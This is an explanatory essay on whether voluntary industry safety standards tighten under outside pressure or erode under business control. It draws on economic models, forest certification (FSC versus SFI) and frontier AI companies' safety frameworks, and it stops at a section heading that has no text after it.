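# Do Voluntary Industry Safety Standards Tighten Under Pressure and Weaken Under Business Control?

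## What voluntary safety standards are and how they can tighten or weaken

A voluntary safety standard is a written safety requirement that no law obliges a firm to adopt. Such standards exist for toys, bunk beds, fireworks, electric heaters and many other products, and most consist of tests. *You Can Help*, a consumer guide from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), gives the example of an office chair. The chair must bear a certain weight without breaking, but the manufacturer can decide how to make it strong enough.

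Many industry standards exist only so that one company's parts will fit another's. Firms readily follow these standards because a plug that fits no socket will not sell. The legal scholar McAllister (2014) points out in *Harnessing Private Regulation* that safety and environmental standards make a firm bear costs that would otherwise fall on other people, so the market alone gives it less reason to write or obey them. In 1990, only about a tenth of American National Standards dealt with health and safety.

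### Who writes them

A standard body is an organisation that writes, revises or enforces a standard. Some are trade associations, such as the Window Covering Manufacturers Association in the United States, whose members make the products the standard covers. Others are consensus bodies, which bring manufacturers together with users, testing laboratories, officials and consumers. ASTM International, an American consensus body, had issued over 12,000 standards by 2013, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards organisations, had issued more than 18,000. A consensus body must hear and answer objections, but it doesn't need everyone to agree. Many American bodies work under the rules of the American National Standards Institute, which require them to let any party with a direct and material interest take part, state objections and appeal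 (ANSI, 2025).

Multistakeholder bodies also give votes to outsiders such as unions, environmental groups or customers. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, is the best-known example. At the other extreme, a single company can write a code for itself or its suppliers.

These bodies also differ in who checks compliance. *Sustainability Standards* (Lambin and Thorlakson, 2018), a review of farming and forestry schemes, distinguishes checks by the firm itself (first party), by someone associated with the firm (second party) and by an independent group (third party). In its classification, campaign groups' certificates rely on third parties, while industry and company standards may use any of the three.

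Even when participation is open, industry representatives tend to do much of the drafting, as CPSC acknowledges. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) lists obstacles for everyone else, including membership fees, drafts that the public usually cannot read, finished standards that cost hundreds of pounds, and a shortage of technical experts who do not already work in industry. Some bodies waive their membership fees for consumers who ask, but the other obstacles remain.

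### Why firms follow them

Customers are often the most direct reason a company follows a voluntary standard. A large buyer can write a standard into its contracts, and a supplier that ignores it loses the business. McAllister cites a 2007 study in which more than half of the top firms in eight sectors imposed environmental requirements on their suppliers. Governments can do the same when they buy.

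Complying with a standard also gives a firm some protection, though seldom complete, if someone sues after an accident, because a court may treat the standard as a measure of reasonable behaviour. Insurers can charge more, or refuse cover, where a firm falls short of accepted practice. ANSI names insurance among the interests that may merit a category of their own on a standards committee.

Fear of regulation can also push an industry to set standards. Many observers see Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety and environmental programme, as an attempt to head off regulation after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in India. American law gives makers of consumer products a specific way to do this. Since 1981 the CPSC has had to rely on a voluntary standard instead of issuing a mandatory rule if the voluntary standard would adequately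 reduce the risk and most of the industry is likely to comply. An industry that wants to avoid a federal rule therefore has good reason to produce a standard that is just adequate, but less reason to go beyond that.

All of these are forms of external pressure, meaning a threat or demand from outside the industry. So are campaigns and public anger after an accident. Firms also have their own motives. McAllister notes that an industry association may set standards to cut its members' compliance costs or keep out new competitors.

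### What control of a standard body consists of

A body is business-controlled if the regulated firms, or associations they run, can make or block its decisions. If firms hold only some of the votes, "partial control" is more accurate, and their share should be stated because small differences in it can matter a good deal.

The table shows what firms can do without other members' support in an imaginary twelve-member body under two common approval rules. It assumes that everyone votes and that the firms' representatives vote together. ANSI gives the two-thirds rule as an example of how a body might define consensus.

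| Seats held by firms | Simple majority (7 votes to pass) | Two-thirds (8 votes to pass) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (a third) | Can neither pass nor block | Can neither pass nor block |
| 5 | Can neither pass nor block | Can block |
| 6 (half) | Can block | Can block |
| 7 | Can pass or block | Can block |
| 8 (two-thirds) | Can pass or block | Can pass or block |

Firms with half the seats can block any proposal under either rule. Firms with a third of the seats cannot, though they fall just short under the two-thirds rule. ANSI's version of that rule does not count abstentions, so if one of the eight outsiders abstains, the other seven supply only 64 per cent of the eleven remaining votes and the proposal fails.

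ANSI's traditional benchmark for committees on safety standards is also a third, meaning that no single interest should hold more than a third of the membership. On other subjects, the benchmark is only that no interest should hold a majority. Neither is a rigid cap. A body that misses its benchmark must try to recruit other members, and nobody has to test whether one interest dominates unless an affected party complains in writing.

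Firms that can only block changes to a standard can keep it from getting stricter, but they cannot loosen it. To do that, they need enough votes to pass a change, either on their own or with allies. Blocking can still reduce protection where products change quickly, because a standard that nobody can update covers less and less of the actual danger.

Control over a standard depends on more than who votes on its text. A board may decide which proposals reach a vote, and a veto lets one member block a proposal that would otherwise take half the votes to stop. Funding also matters, because a body that lives on its members' dues will hesitate to drive them away. The choice of inspectors matters too. McAllister observes that the company under audit often arranges and pays for the audit, and cites an observer of garment factory audits in Asia who saw auditors make short visits with too little interviewing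 or inspection. Finally, control depends on who can revise the rules, since a firm with that power can change a rule it dislikes and so seldom needs to break it.

### Ratcheting up, erosion and stringency

Ratcheting up means tightening a standard repeatedly and keeping each gain. A single strict revision after a scandal does not qualify, especially if the next revision undoes it.

A standard can erode, or lose strength, in three ways. The standards body may drop a requirement or change "must" to "should". Enforcement may weaken while the text stays the same, because inspectors come less often or ignore violations they find. Or the body may keep both the requirement and the inspectors but postpone the deadline by two years, and then by two more. Someone who reads only the rulebook will miss the weaker enforcement and may miss the delays.

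Weak enforcement shows erosion, though, only if there is evidence that enforcement was once stronger. According to McAllister, Responsible Care had rarely, if ever, withdrawn a company's status in twenty-five years. That is a poor record, but if the programme never punished anyone, it has not become more lenient.

A standard's stringency, or how strict its text is, also needs to be measured in parts. Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, separate three measures that earlier studies of forestry rules tended to mix. Scope is the range of issues a standard covers. Prescriptiveness is how specific and binding its wording is. The performance level is how much a firm must achieve.

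An invented rule for room heaters shows why scope, prescriptiveness and performance level need to be judged separately. The first version reads: "The heater must switch itself off within five seconds of tipping over." Some years later, the manufacturers' association issues a second version: "The heater must switch itself off within twenty seconds of tipping over, and its grille must stay below 60°C." The scope has grown from one hazard to two, and the wording is as binding as before. But the performance level on tipping has dropped, because a fallen heater may now stay on for four times as long. The association's claim that the standard covers twice as many hazards and a critic's claim that it has become weaker would both be true. If the second version had instead said that heaters "should aim to" switch off within two seconds, the performance level would have risen, but prescriptiveness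 would have fallen because manufacturers could ignore the requirement.

Lambin and Thorlakson count the independence of inspectors as part of a standard's stringency. Judge-Lord and colleagues consider only the written requirements, not auditing or enforcement. The narrower definition is more helpful here because it separates strict requirements from lax inspection, and that combination is one of the more common complaints about voluntary standards.

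### Three claims, and what would count against them

People who write about voluntary standards often run three claims together. Each could be true while the others are false.

One claim is that external pressure makes standards stricter. It would count against this if industries under heavy pressure left their standards alone, or if industries under none tightened theirs just as fast. An accident also cannot explain a revision that a committee had already drafted. If pressure adds new topics to a standard but no binding requirements, that supports the claim only on scope. The effect may also not last. McAllister notes that companies have often adopted codes because campaigners, shareholders or governments pushed them to, and that this pressure may subside once the code exists. In that case, pressure would tighten standards without preventing them from loosening later.

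The claim about business control is that standards weaken once the regulated firms control the body that sets or enforces them. The strongest evidence against it would be a case where industry took over and the text, inspections and deadlines all stayed as strict or became stricter. It would also count against the claim if standards weakened similarly over the same years in bodies that firms did not control, since that would suggest another cause. Evidence that industry-run standards are weaker than their rivals is relevant but does not prove the claim, because those standards may have been weak from the start. Firms also do not always want weak rules, since strict ones can help keep out competitors.

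The remaining claim is that proliferation, or growth in the number of standards covering the same risk, delays compliance because firms wait to see which standard will win or point to one they already follow. The claim would be doubtful if firms facing several standards complied as promptly as firms facing one, or if the delay had begun before the second standard appeared. A separate concern is that rival standards undercut one another. Lambin and Thorlakson report mixed results on this. Competition accompanied stronger standards in forestry, but in coffee weak standards emerged and captured market share. Neither finding shows how long firms took to comply.

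### Frontier safety frameworks

Some of the newest voluntary standards come from frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. It typically lists dangerous capabilities, such as substantially helping someone build a biological weapon, and commits the company to test for them and to add safeguards when a model reaches a set threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, the research group that introduced the idea in 2023, lists twelve companies with a published policy: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. All twelve policies describe safeguards for models in use, nine state conditions for halting a model's deployment, and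 eight state conditions for halting its development. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* named six other organisations, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had signed an international pledge to publish a framework but had not yet done so. Each developer writes its own framework, which is equivalent to holding every seat in the voting table.

### Erosion or justified revision?

Loosening a standard is sometimes justified. Suppose the heater makers had learned that the five-second switch cut the power whenever a child or a dog bumped the heater, and that annoyed owners were taping it down. A twenty-second switch that people leave alone might then prevent more fires. A justified revision drops or relaxes a requirement because experience has shown that it does not work or that something else works better. Erosion reduces protection without such a reason.

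A justified change to a safety standard and a weakening of it can look identical from outside. Published reasons are weak evidence of which one has happened, because the body that made the change also writes the explanation. A change log is better, since it shows outsiders everything that was removed, including anything the announcement left out. A substitute safeguard, such as a fuse that cuts the current when a heater overheats, is better still because outsiders can test whether it works. Timing also matters. A firm that discovers a flaw in its rule just as it is about to break that rule may be right about the flaw, but the timing calls for more explanation.

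Laws have begun to require some of this evidence for AI frameworks. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, but it contains no test of whether the justification is good enough. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws that cover safety frameworks. In Europe, companies can sign a code of practice as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code requires every update to include a change log with the version number, the date, and how and why the framework changed. It also requires the framework to be at least state of the art, a standard critics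 can use to judge revisions.

Large developers in California must now have a framework, but they still largely choose what to put in it. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that state law sets no substantive standard that a model must meet before release. California proposed safety and security standards for developers on 18 November 2026, but only as recommendations for legislation, as Varona reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026). For now, a large developer breaks the law if it ignores its own framework, but it may rewrite the framework if it explains the change. Revisions are therefore the natural place to look for any weakening. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023.

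## Theories of why industries tighten their standards and later loosen them

Economists, lawyers and sociologists explain differently why voluntary standards tighten and later loosen. Some think an industry adopts a standard to protect itself from the law and stops maintaining it when the danger passes. Others expect competition between firms to push standards up, or think that safety rules slip without anyone deciding to relax them. These theories imply different conditions under which a standard will weaken, so the history of real standards can help to test them.

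### Heading off a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that consumers will organise and lobby for a law only if it would improve matters by more than the campaign costs. An industry can therefore prevent a campaign by improving matters somewhat itself.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a law would be worth 50 to the public and that winning it would cost the public 30. If firms voluntarily provide a benefit worth 21, the law would add only 29, which is less than the campaign would cost. The public gets less than half of what the law would have delivered, but it is still slightly better off than if it had campaigned and won, which would have left it with 20 after costs. Firms can therefore pre-empt a law cheaply without leaving the public worse off.

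The industry makes a similar calculation. In the illustrative example below, a law would cost it 100 and a voluntary standard 20.

| | Strong threat | Faded threat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a law without the standard | 50% | 15% |
| Chance of a law with the standard | 10% | 3% |
| Expected saving from the standard | 40 | 12 |
| Cost of the standard | 20 | 20 |
| Net result for the industry | Gain of 20 | Loss of 8 |

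Firms adopt the standard under the strong threat because spending 20 saves them an expected 40, and they abandon it when the threat fades because the same 20 then saves only 12. The standard removes four-fifths of the risk of a law in both columns, but under the weaker threat there is less risk to remove. With that reduction, the standard is worth its cost only while the chance of a law without it is above 25 per cent. The incentive also disappears if the law passes anyway.

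Whether firms keep the standard depends on what the 20 pays for. If 12 of it went on equipment they have already bought, keeping the standard costs only another 8, which is less than the 12 it still saves, so they will keep it. On this reasoning, firms are likely to drop requirements with continuing costs, such as inspections, specialist staff or a delay before each product launch, before requirements they have already built into their machines.

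Maxwell and colleagues also tested the model on releases of toxic chemicals, using growth in conservation group membership as a measure of the threat of regulation. They found that a greater threat led firms to release less. The measure is indirect, because a place with more conservationists may also have more customers and neighbours who complain. The result concerns rising pressure, so it supports the claim that pressure tightens conduct but doesn't show that firms relax when the pressure goes away.

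Pre-emption works only if a voluntary programme weakens the demand for a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, published in the *American Political Science Review*, describes experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

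### The free-rider problem

The table treats the industry as one decision-maker, but each firm decides for itself. Suppose the industry has ten equal firms. The standard costs each firm 2, and a law would cost each firm 10, so cutting the chance of a law from 50 to 10 per cent is worth 4 to each. If one firm quits and the chance of a law rises from 10 to 14 per cent, that firm saves 2 and its expected cost from a law rises by only 0.4. The other nine have the same incentive to quit, and if they all do, the standard collapses, although every firm would have been better off keeping it. A firm can also free-ride by joining the programme and neglecting the work.

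If one departure were enough to ruin the industry's reputation, however, and the chance of a law jumped straight back to 50 per cent, a firm would lose 4 to save 2 by quitting, so it would stay. The experiments on full membership suggest that holdouts do reduce goodwill towards an industry, though not necessarily by that much. They also suggest a trade-off, because a programme that every firm joins impresses outsiders most but may have to be light enough for the least willing firm to accept.

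### Enforcing just enough to keep the government out

An industry can have strict written standards but lax inspection, and *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) explains why it might prefer this. The paper studies bodies such as the New York Stock Exchange, to which the American government delegates some of the policing of financial firms. In its model, a broker invests a customer's money and is the only one who sees the result. If the investment does well, the broker can report a poor result and keep the difference.

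Customers can protect themselves against this by paying the broker a success fee so large that he earns more by being honest than by cheating, or by relying on inspectors to catch cheats. The more often inspectors check, the smaller the fee needs to be. An association that serves its members will therefore choose fewer inspections than customers would, to keep fees high. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that control over enforcement gives considerable market power to firms that otherwise compete with one another.

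The threat of government inspection leads the association to check more than it otherwise would. Government inspectors cost more than the association's own, and customers bear that cost, which drives some of them away. Suppose the government wants 30 per cent of reported poor results checked, while the association, left alone, would check 5 per cent. If the association checks only 5 per cent, the government will check the other 25. Members face the same scrutiny either way, so the association does better to check the full 30 per cent itself and keep the more expensive inspectors out. It has no reason to check more. If the government later wants only 10 per cent checked, the association can cut its own checks to 10 per cent without changing its rules.

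This result depends on the government being able to see how much the association really checks. Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, worked out what happens when the association can announce strict inspections and then carry out fewer. If the government trusted the announcement and did no inspections itself, the association would gain by inspecting less than it had announced. A government that understands this does all the inspecting itself, and the association does none. Both are worse off, because the government's inspectors are more expensive.

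Laboratory experiments in which people play the roles of government and association have supported both versions. Van Koten and Ortmann's *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (2016) supported the predictions of DeMarzo and colleagues, and van Koten's later experiments supported the bleaker prediction for hidden inspections. The experiments show that people respond to these incentives roughly as the models assume, though trade associations may not behave like players in a laboratory.

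Van Koten's remedy only requires the government to verify that the association does what it has announced, and to punish it if it doesn't. California's law on AI frameworks has a similar form. But van Koten's remedy works only if the government would also step in when the announced level is too low, and California has set no minimum.

Inspection by an industry body can even leave customers worse off than having no such body. Customers can punish a suspect firm by taking their business elsewhere, but DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007) show in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* that the industry's own investigations may replace that penalty, which benefits the firms but harms their customers. These models all concern fraud against customers. Firms have still less reason to inspect thoroughly where an accident would also injure people who buy nothing from the industry.

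### Rankings that push firms upwards

In *Ratcheting Labor Standards*, Sabel, O'Rourke and Fung (2000) set out a more hopeful theory. They studied factory work in poor countries, where campaigners had pressed well-known brands to adopt codes of conduct. They accepted that such codes were easy to abuse, because a company could make vague promises and hire a compliant inspector to vouch for them. To prevent this, they proposed making firms compete in public.

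Each firm would report its wages, hours and working conditions to an accredited monitor. The monitor would check the report, rank the firm against comparable firms on both its current performance and its rate of improvement, and publish the ranking and the method used. Monitors would also compete, because firms with good records would seek out strict monitors to prove it, and the published methods would reveal which monitors were lenient. Over time, practices that leading firms had shown to be feasible would become the minimum for everyone, since a lagging firm could hardly call a requirement impossible when a similar competitor already met it. The next round of competition would start from that new minimum.

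Sabel and colleagues saw the beginnings of such a system at Nike, whose suppliers ran more than 350 factories with about 500,000 workers. Nike scored these factories, giving double weight to labour and environmental performance, and told each supplier how it compared with others in the same country. High scorers often won better orders, and Nike cancelled some contracts over poor scores. But outsiders couldn't verify the scores or compare them with those of Nike's competitors, and there was little research on whether conditions had improved. Reebok went further in Indonesia, where it gave a local non-profit full access to two factories and control of the public report. The non-profit did more than 1,400 hours of research in the factories.

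The scheme needs three things that a ranking can't supply by itself: people outside the industry who care about the results, monitors who collect comparable data, and some penalty for firms that refuse to take part, such as government sanctions or a consumer campaign. A firm that sells unbranded parts to other businesses may have no outside audience. Ratcheting therefore depends on external pressure as much as pre-emption does, but it adds a way to keep gains, since each improvement becomes the baseline for the next comparison.

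Several economists criticised the idea in the magazine *Boston Review*. Kaushik Basu objected that it would favour large firms. Reebok could move football stitching into one factory and keep children out, but Pakistani families who stitched at home couldn't prove that their children didn't help. Basu also feared that shoppers in rich countries would boycott goods over wages that shocked them, and so destroy the jobs. Pranab Bardhan worried that better conditions in monitored factories might raise the cost of labour and reduce hiring, which would push other people into worse work elsewhere.

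In their reply, Fung, O'Rourke and Sabel argued that campaigners could push for firms to be measured on these side effects too, so that a firm would have to deal with them to keep its ranking. This would work only if somebody noticed harm to people whom the monitors don't count. The three didn't address Basu's point about small producers, but they shared their critics' worry about collusion between firms and monitors, and they called their own proposal speculative and incomplete.

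### Why a firm may hide what it can do

Ian Ayres, another critic in the exchange, argued that continuous improvement would make companies less willing to cooperate, because they could never be sure they had done enough if the standards always rose. He preferred to have firms publish the average hourly labour cost of each product and let consumers judge. Fung and colleagues answered that this figure would tend to leave out health and safety, which are hard to price.

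Ayres's worry resembles what economists call the ratchet effect. Bhaskar (2014) recounts that Soviet planners raised a factory's target after it met or beat the old one, which gave its manager a reason to hold back. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modeled the problem mathematically, with an enterprise weighing the reward for good results now against harder targets later.

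The loss of incentive can be large. Suppose a manager earns a bonus of 1 for each unit above target, and each year the planner moves the target halfway towards the factory's latest output. If the manager discounts future bonuses at 10 per cent a year, an extra unit earns 1 today but reduces later bonuses by about 0.83 in today's value, leaving a net reward of about 0.17.

*Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, by Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, describes a planner who can't simply order a factory to do its best, because the factory's manager knows more about what it can produce. The planner learns from the factory's results and revises the incentives accordingly, so good results reveal information the manager would rather keep private. A maker of room heaters is in the same position if regulators or rivals turn its best result into next year's requirement. It may be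 able to make a heater that switches off within two seconds of tipping over, but still prefer to sell one that takes five.

Ratcheting Labor Standards partly avoids this problem because a firm's target depends on what other firms achieve. One company among hundreds barely moves the benchmark, so holding back gains it little and may lower its ranking. When an industry has only a handful of firms, each one's results move the benchmark much more, and the firms can more easily reach an unspoken understanding to hold back. A leading firm that wants to keep out competitors may still welcome a tougher requirement.

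Evidence from inside companies is more encouraging than the theory. *The Ratchet Effect*, a study of senior managers and executives based on annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, found that good results did lead to higher targets. But managers who had done well tended to find their next target easier to meet, so the study rejected the ratchet effect for this group. Their targets came from their own employers, who may have wanted to keep them motivated, and a regulator or a rival has less reason to be lenient. Still, a rising target alone is not enough to make people hold back.

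### Matching the weakest or the best

Competition can raise or lower safety, depending partly on which firm the rules use as the benchmark. In a hypothetical example, three firms have safety levels of 80, 70 and 40, safety costs money, and customers don't pay extra for it.

| Starting level | Level if each firm may drop to that of its weakest rival | Level if each firm must match the best |
|---|---|---|
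| 80 | 40 | 80 |
| 70 | 40 | 80 |
| 40 | 40 | 80 |

If each firm may lower its standard to its weakest rival's level, all three end at 40. One laggard is enough to pull the others down, even though the average started above 63. If a fourth firm enters at 20, the others may follow it to 20. None of these moves breaks a rule. A marginal-risk clause, which lets an AI developer judge its risk by what it adds to the risk competitors already create, can work in a similar way.

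If each firm must match the best, those at 70 and 40 must rise to 80. The leader must then improve to regain first place, and if it moves to 85, the others must follow. This assumes that the firms can reach the higher level at similar cost, which is why Sabel and colleagues wanted to compare similar firms. If matching the leader would cost the weakest firm five times as much, that firm might leave the market or, if it can, the scheme.

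A firm might also lower its safety level because it wrongly believes that a rival has done so. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, hoped that international standards would help prevent this. If AI laboratories credibly and publicly committed to specific standards, they would learn something about one another's practices and have more reason to trust one another. But Cihon warned that market forces alone would not lead laboratories to adopt standards for fundamental research, and that leading laboratories concerned about safety were not taking part in standards work at the time.

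### Three pathways for private AI standards

The motives behind a private standard also affect how long it is likely to last. *Governing AI through Ethical Standards* (Auld, Casovan and colleagues, 2022) draws on earlier private schemes to describe three pathways. In "oppose and fend off", companies offer a standard to keep the state from acting, as in the pre-emption model. In "engage and push", companies or campaign groups use private standards to influence what the state does. Those who "lead and inspire" try to change how people understand ethical AI.

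A company's response to a proposed law often reveals why it wrote its safety standard, even when the text of the standard may not. A company that wants to fend off the state will cite its standard as proof that no law is necessary, and will probably lose interest in the standard once the bill dies. A company that wants to push the state to act will lobby for a law modelled on its standard. If it succeeds, later managers can't easily weaken the requirement, but the public may be left with whatever level the company chose. A standard meant to lead depends on the company's own commitment, so it may outlast a political threat but not a change of management or a shortage of money.

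In 2022, Auld and colleagues judged that AI ethics standards mostly fitted the "engage and push" path. They thought this might favour the earliest standards, because an early lead tends to reinforce itself. But they did not expect the pattern to be stable, because demands on those who govern AI would shift, dramatic events would draw attention to new problems, and standards would change as they spread to different places. They predicted that private standards would keep multiplying, some of them designed to keep the state out.

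### Slippage that nobody decides on

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how standards can loosen without anyone deciding to relax them, whereas in most of these accounts firms do so knowingly. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance in a study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing all seven crew members. Engineers had seen for years that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but each shuttle came home safely, and NASA gradually came to treat the erosion as acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in freezing weather, but managers who sincerely believed the launch was safe overruled them.

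Barkett and colleagues name four mechanisms behind this kind of slippage. Production pressure shifts the burden of proof, so people who urge caution must show that something is dangerous. Past success gives false assurance because people take the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. Structural secrecy, an unintended effect of the division of labour, keeps warnings from reaching those who could act on them. Independent oversight erodes as inspectors and the people they inspect grow used to working together. Before the two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, Boeing employees did much of the safety certification on behalf of the American aviation regulator.

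Barkett and colleagues see all four mechanisms at work in AI development, where companies write, apply and enforce the frameworks meant to restrain them. They concede that their evidence does not prove this. They chose their historical cases because investigators had documented the disasters thoroughly, so the cases can show how standards slip but not how often slippage ends in disaster. Many organisations may have worked under the same pressures without an accident. Revised policies and the resignations of safety researchers are also inconclusive, since both would be expected at a company that is learning.

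They propose a test. Revisions to companies' frameworks should follow new safety findings if the companies are learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's product launch, if standards are slipping. This would help distinguish learning from slippage, but not slippage from deliberate calculation, because a cynical company would also loosen its rules after a rival's launch. To distinguish those two, investigators would need internal records showing whether managers knew they were accepting more risk.

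### Where the predictions conflict

The theories part ways most clearly over what happens when circumstances change.

| Theory | The threat of a law fades | Years pass without an accident | Firms must publish comparable safety results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emption | Firms trim or drop the standard | No change unless the threat fades too | No change unless the results alter the threat |
| Just-enough enforcement | Inspections become rarer | No change unless the government loses interest | Inspection improves only if the results expose lax checks |
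| Ratcheting Labor Standards | The standard holds while outsiders keep comparing firms | The standard keeps rising | Leaders improve and others follow |
| Ratchet effect | Little change | Little change | Firms hold back if their results set later targets |
| Normalization of deviance | Little change | Safeguards slip | Slippage slows only if somebody independent acts on the results |

Accidents are poor evidence for choosing between pre-emption and normalization of deviance, because both theories predict that standards will tighten afterwards. An accident makes a law more likely and also destroys false assurance. Both theories also predict weaker standards after a long quiet spell, when legislators have moved on and people inside the industry have grown complacent. A threat of legislation when nothing has gone wrong is a better test. Pre-emption implies that the industry will then tighten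 its standard, while normalization of deviance gives no reason to expect the standard to stop weakening.

Optimists and economists who study the ratchet effect disagree about what publishing results does to standards. The behavior of leading firms can help show who is right. If these firms announce improvements that nobody required, the competition that Sabel and colleagues hoped for is probably working. If they keep improvements quiet, or lobby against making their best practices mandatory, they are behaving more like Soviet factory managers.

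The theories also differ on the effect of business control. The model of just-enough enforcement implies that an industry's own inspectors will be lax from the start and will become laxer only if the government loses interest. That model would fit a decline that follows industry's takeover from a stricter body, but normalization of deviance would better fit a decline under unchanged management while the government remained just as watchful. Sabel and colleagues consider control less important than publicity, and would even let a company monitor itself if outsiders can check and compare the results.

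## Forest certification: comparing two rival rulebooks over time

Forest certification is a good place to test these theories because two rival organisations have written rules for the same American forests since the mid-1990s, and one of them began as a timber industry programme. To be certified, a landowner agrees to follow rules on matters such as logging, wildlife, water and workers' rights, and pays an auditor to inspect the forest. The timber can then carry a label. Both organisations publish their rulebooks, so researchers can compare successive editions to see which rules each organisation added, tightened or dropped.

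### Two programmes for the same forests

The older programme, the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), was founded after governments failed to agree on a forest treaty. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, environmental groups and northern governments asked for a binding treaty, but developing countries led by Malaysia refused because they feared for their economies and suspected protectionism. Overdevest and Zeitlin (2012) recount in *Assembling an Experimentalist Regime* that Austria also had to withdraw a ban on imports of unsustainably harvested tropical wood after exporting countries complained under world trade rules. In 1993 environmental groups launched the FSC with allies that included some businesses and foundations. Its label would let buyers reward good forestry without waiting for governments.

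The American Forest & Paper Association, the national trade association, answered within two years with the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). Its first code had less than a page of principles and three pages of suggested measures. No environmental group or union helped write the code, and companies did not have to report publicly, meet any measurable target or let an outsider check their work. Between 1998 and 2002, five revisions added mandatory performance measures and a system of independent audits.

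The FSC's main rival in Europe was the PEFC, now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification, which endorses national schemes. Associations of small landowners in countries such as Finland, Sweden and Germany founded it to resist pressure to join the FSC. Annual audits made little sense to owners who might not cut a tree in most years. The PEFC later endorsed the SFI, and by April 2011 it had certified 60 per cent more land than the FSC.

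### Who controls each programme

The FSC's members belong to an environmental, a social or an economic chamber, each with a third of the votes. Changing the FSC's principles requires two-thirds of all votes, so the economic chamber falls just short of a veto. Timber companies hold less than a third of the votes because they share the economic chamber with retailers, auditors and consultants.

The trade association at first controlled the SFI completely. By 2003 it had handed the standard to a separate non-profit with a fifteen-seat board. The forest industry held five seats, environmental and conservation groups held five, and academics, loggers and small landowners shared the rest.

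The SFI board now has eighteen directors, six each from an economic, an environmental and a social sector. SFI (2022) requires 80 per cent of the directors present to approve any action, including at least two from each sector. With all eighteen present, an action needs fifteen votes, so any four directors can block it. The six economic directors can therefore block a stricter rule, but they need at least nine votes from the other sectors to loosen one. The environmental directors can also block a weaker rule. Businesses have only partial control, with a third of the seats, but they do have a veto, which a third of the votes would not give them in the FSC.

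A nominations committee invites people to join the SFI's board, and the full board must approve them. If the 80 per cent rule covers appointments as it covers other actions, four industry directors can block an environmentalist they find too demanding. The industry also supplies much of the SFI's money. In *SFI Takes Issue with Recent Wood Certification Report*, a letter to the sustainable-building publisher BuildingGreen, an SFI executive put licence fees at about 65 per cent of operating revenue in 2024. He denied that the fees influence votes and said that industry held less than a third of the seats. That share depends partly on who counts as industry, since the social sector can include independent loggers and family forest owners, who also earn money from timber.

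### How public comparisons pushed the industry's rules up

Overdevest and Zeitlin attribute the early improvement in the SFI, and in similar schemes elsewhere, to a cycle of campaigning and comparison. They draw on Overdevest's 2010 study, which compared industry-sponsored schemes in three countries between 1995 and 2005.

The cycle started when campaigners targeted large retailers of wood products, which had brands to protect and often couldn't say where their timber came from. B&Q in Britain and Home Depot in the United States adopted policies that favoured FSC wood. According to Overdevest and Zeitlin, retailers did this at first to end the campaigns, but such policies later became ordinary business practice. Timber companies without an FSC certificate risked losing big customers, and the industry's own label would help them only if those customers accepted it as equal to the FSC's.

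Campaigners published detailed comparisons in each major country where a rival to the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) had appeared. They stressed what the rival lacked, such as a balanced board, independent annual audits and consultation with local people. Trellis' *Comparative Analysis of the Forest Stewardship Council and Sustainable Forestry Initiative* (2005) summarises one such report from 2001. The report found that the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) often assumed existing laws would take care of environmental and social goals, and that it had no consistent system for tracing labelled wood back to a certified forest.

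Retailers, government purchasing offices and the World Bank then began making their own comparisons to decide which labels to accept. The industry schemes feared losing these buyers, so they revised their rules, and the next comparison assessed the revised version. The pressure continued even after the rules improved. In BuildingGreen's *Not All Forest Certification Programs Measure Up* (2003), the editors of a directory of green building products agreed that the SFI had moved closer to the FSC, but they still required FSC certification for most of the wood they listed.

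Campaigners hoped that buyers would reject the industry schemes, but unintentionally gave those schemes a list of things to fix. The comparisons also changed the FSC by showing how much easier its rivals were for small landowners to join. The FSC responded by simplifying its procedures for small forests and introducing certificates that several owners could share.

The cycle resembles the public ranking that Sabel and colleagues proposed for factories, except that campaigners compared rulebooks instead of working conditions. It differs from the pre-emption model because no forest treaty was expected after Rio and customers applied most of the pressure, though some companies may have joined a weaker scheme to shield themselves from regulation.

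The evidence for this account is fairly good, because the industry schemes added the specific features that campaigners had said were missing. Many things could explain a general rise in standards, but a point-by-point match is harder to attribute to coincidence. The weakness is that every scheme in the comparison faced campaigners, so there is no unchallenged industry scheme to show how much might have changed without them.

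### Both rulebooks rose and the gap widened

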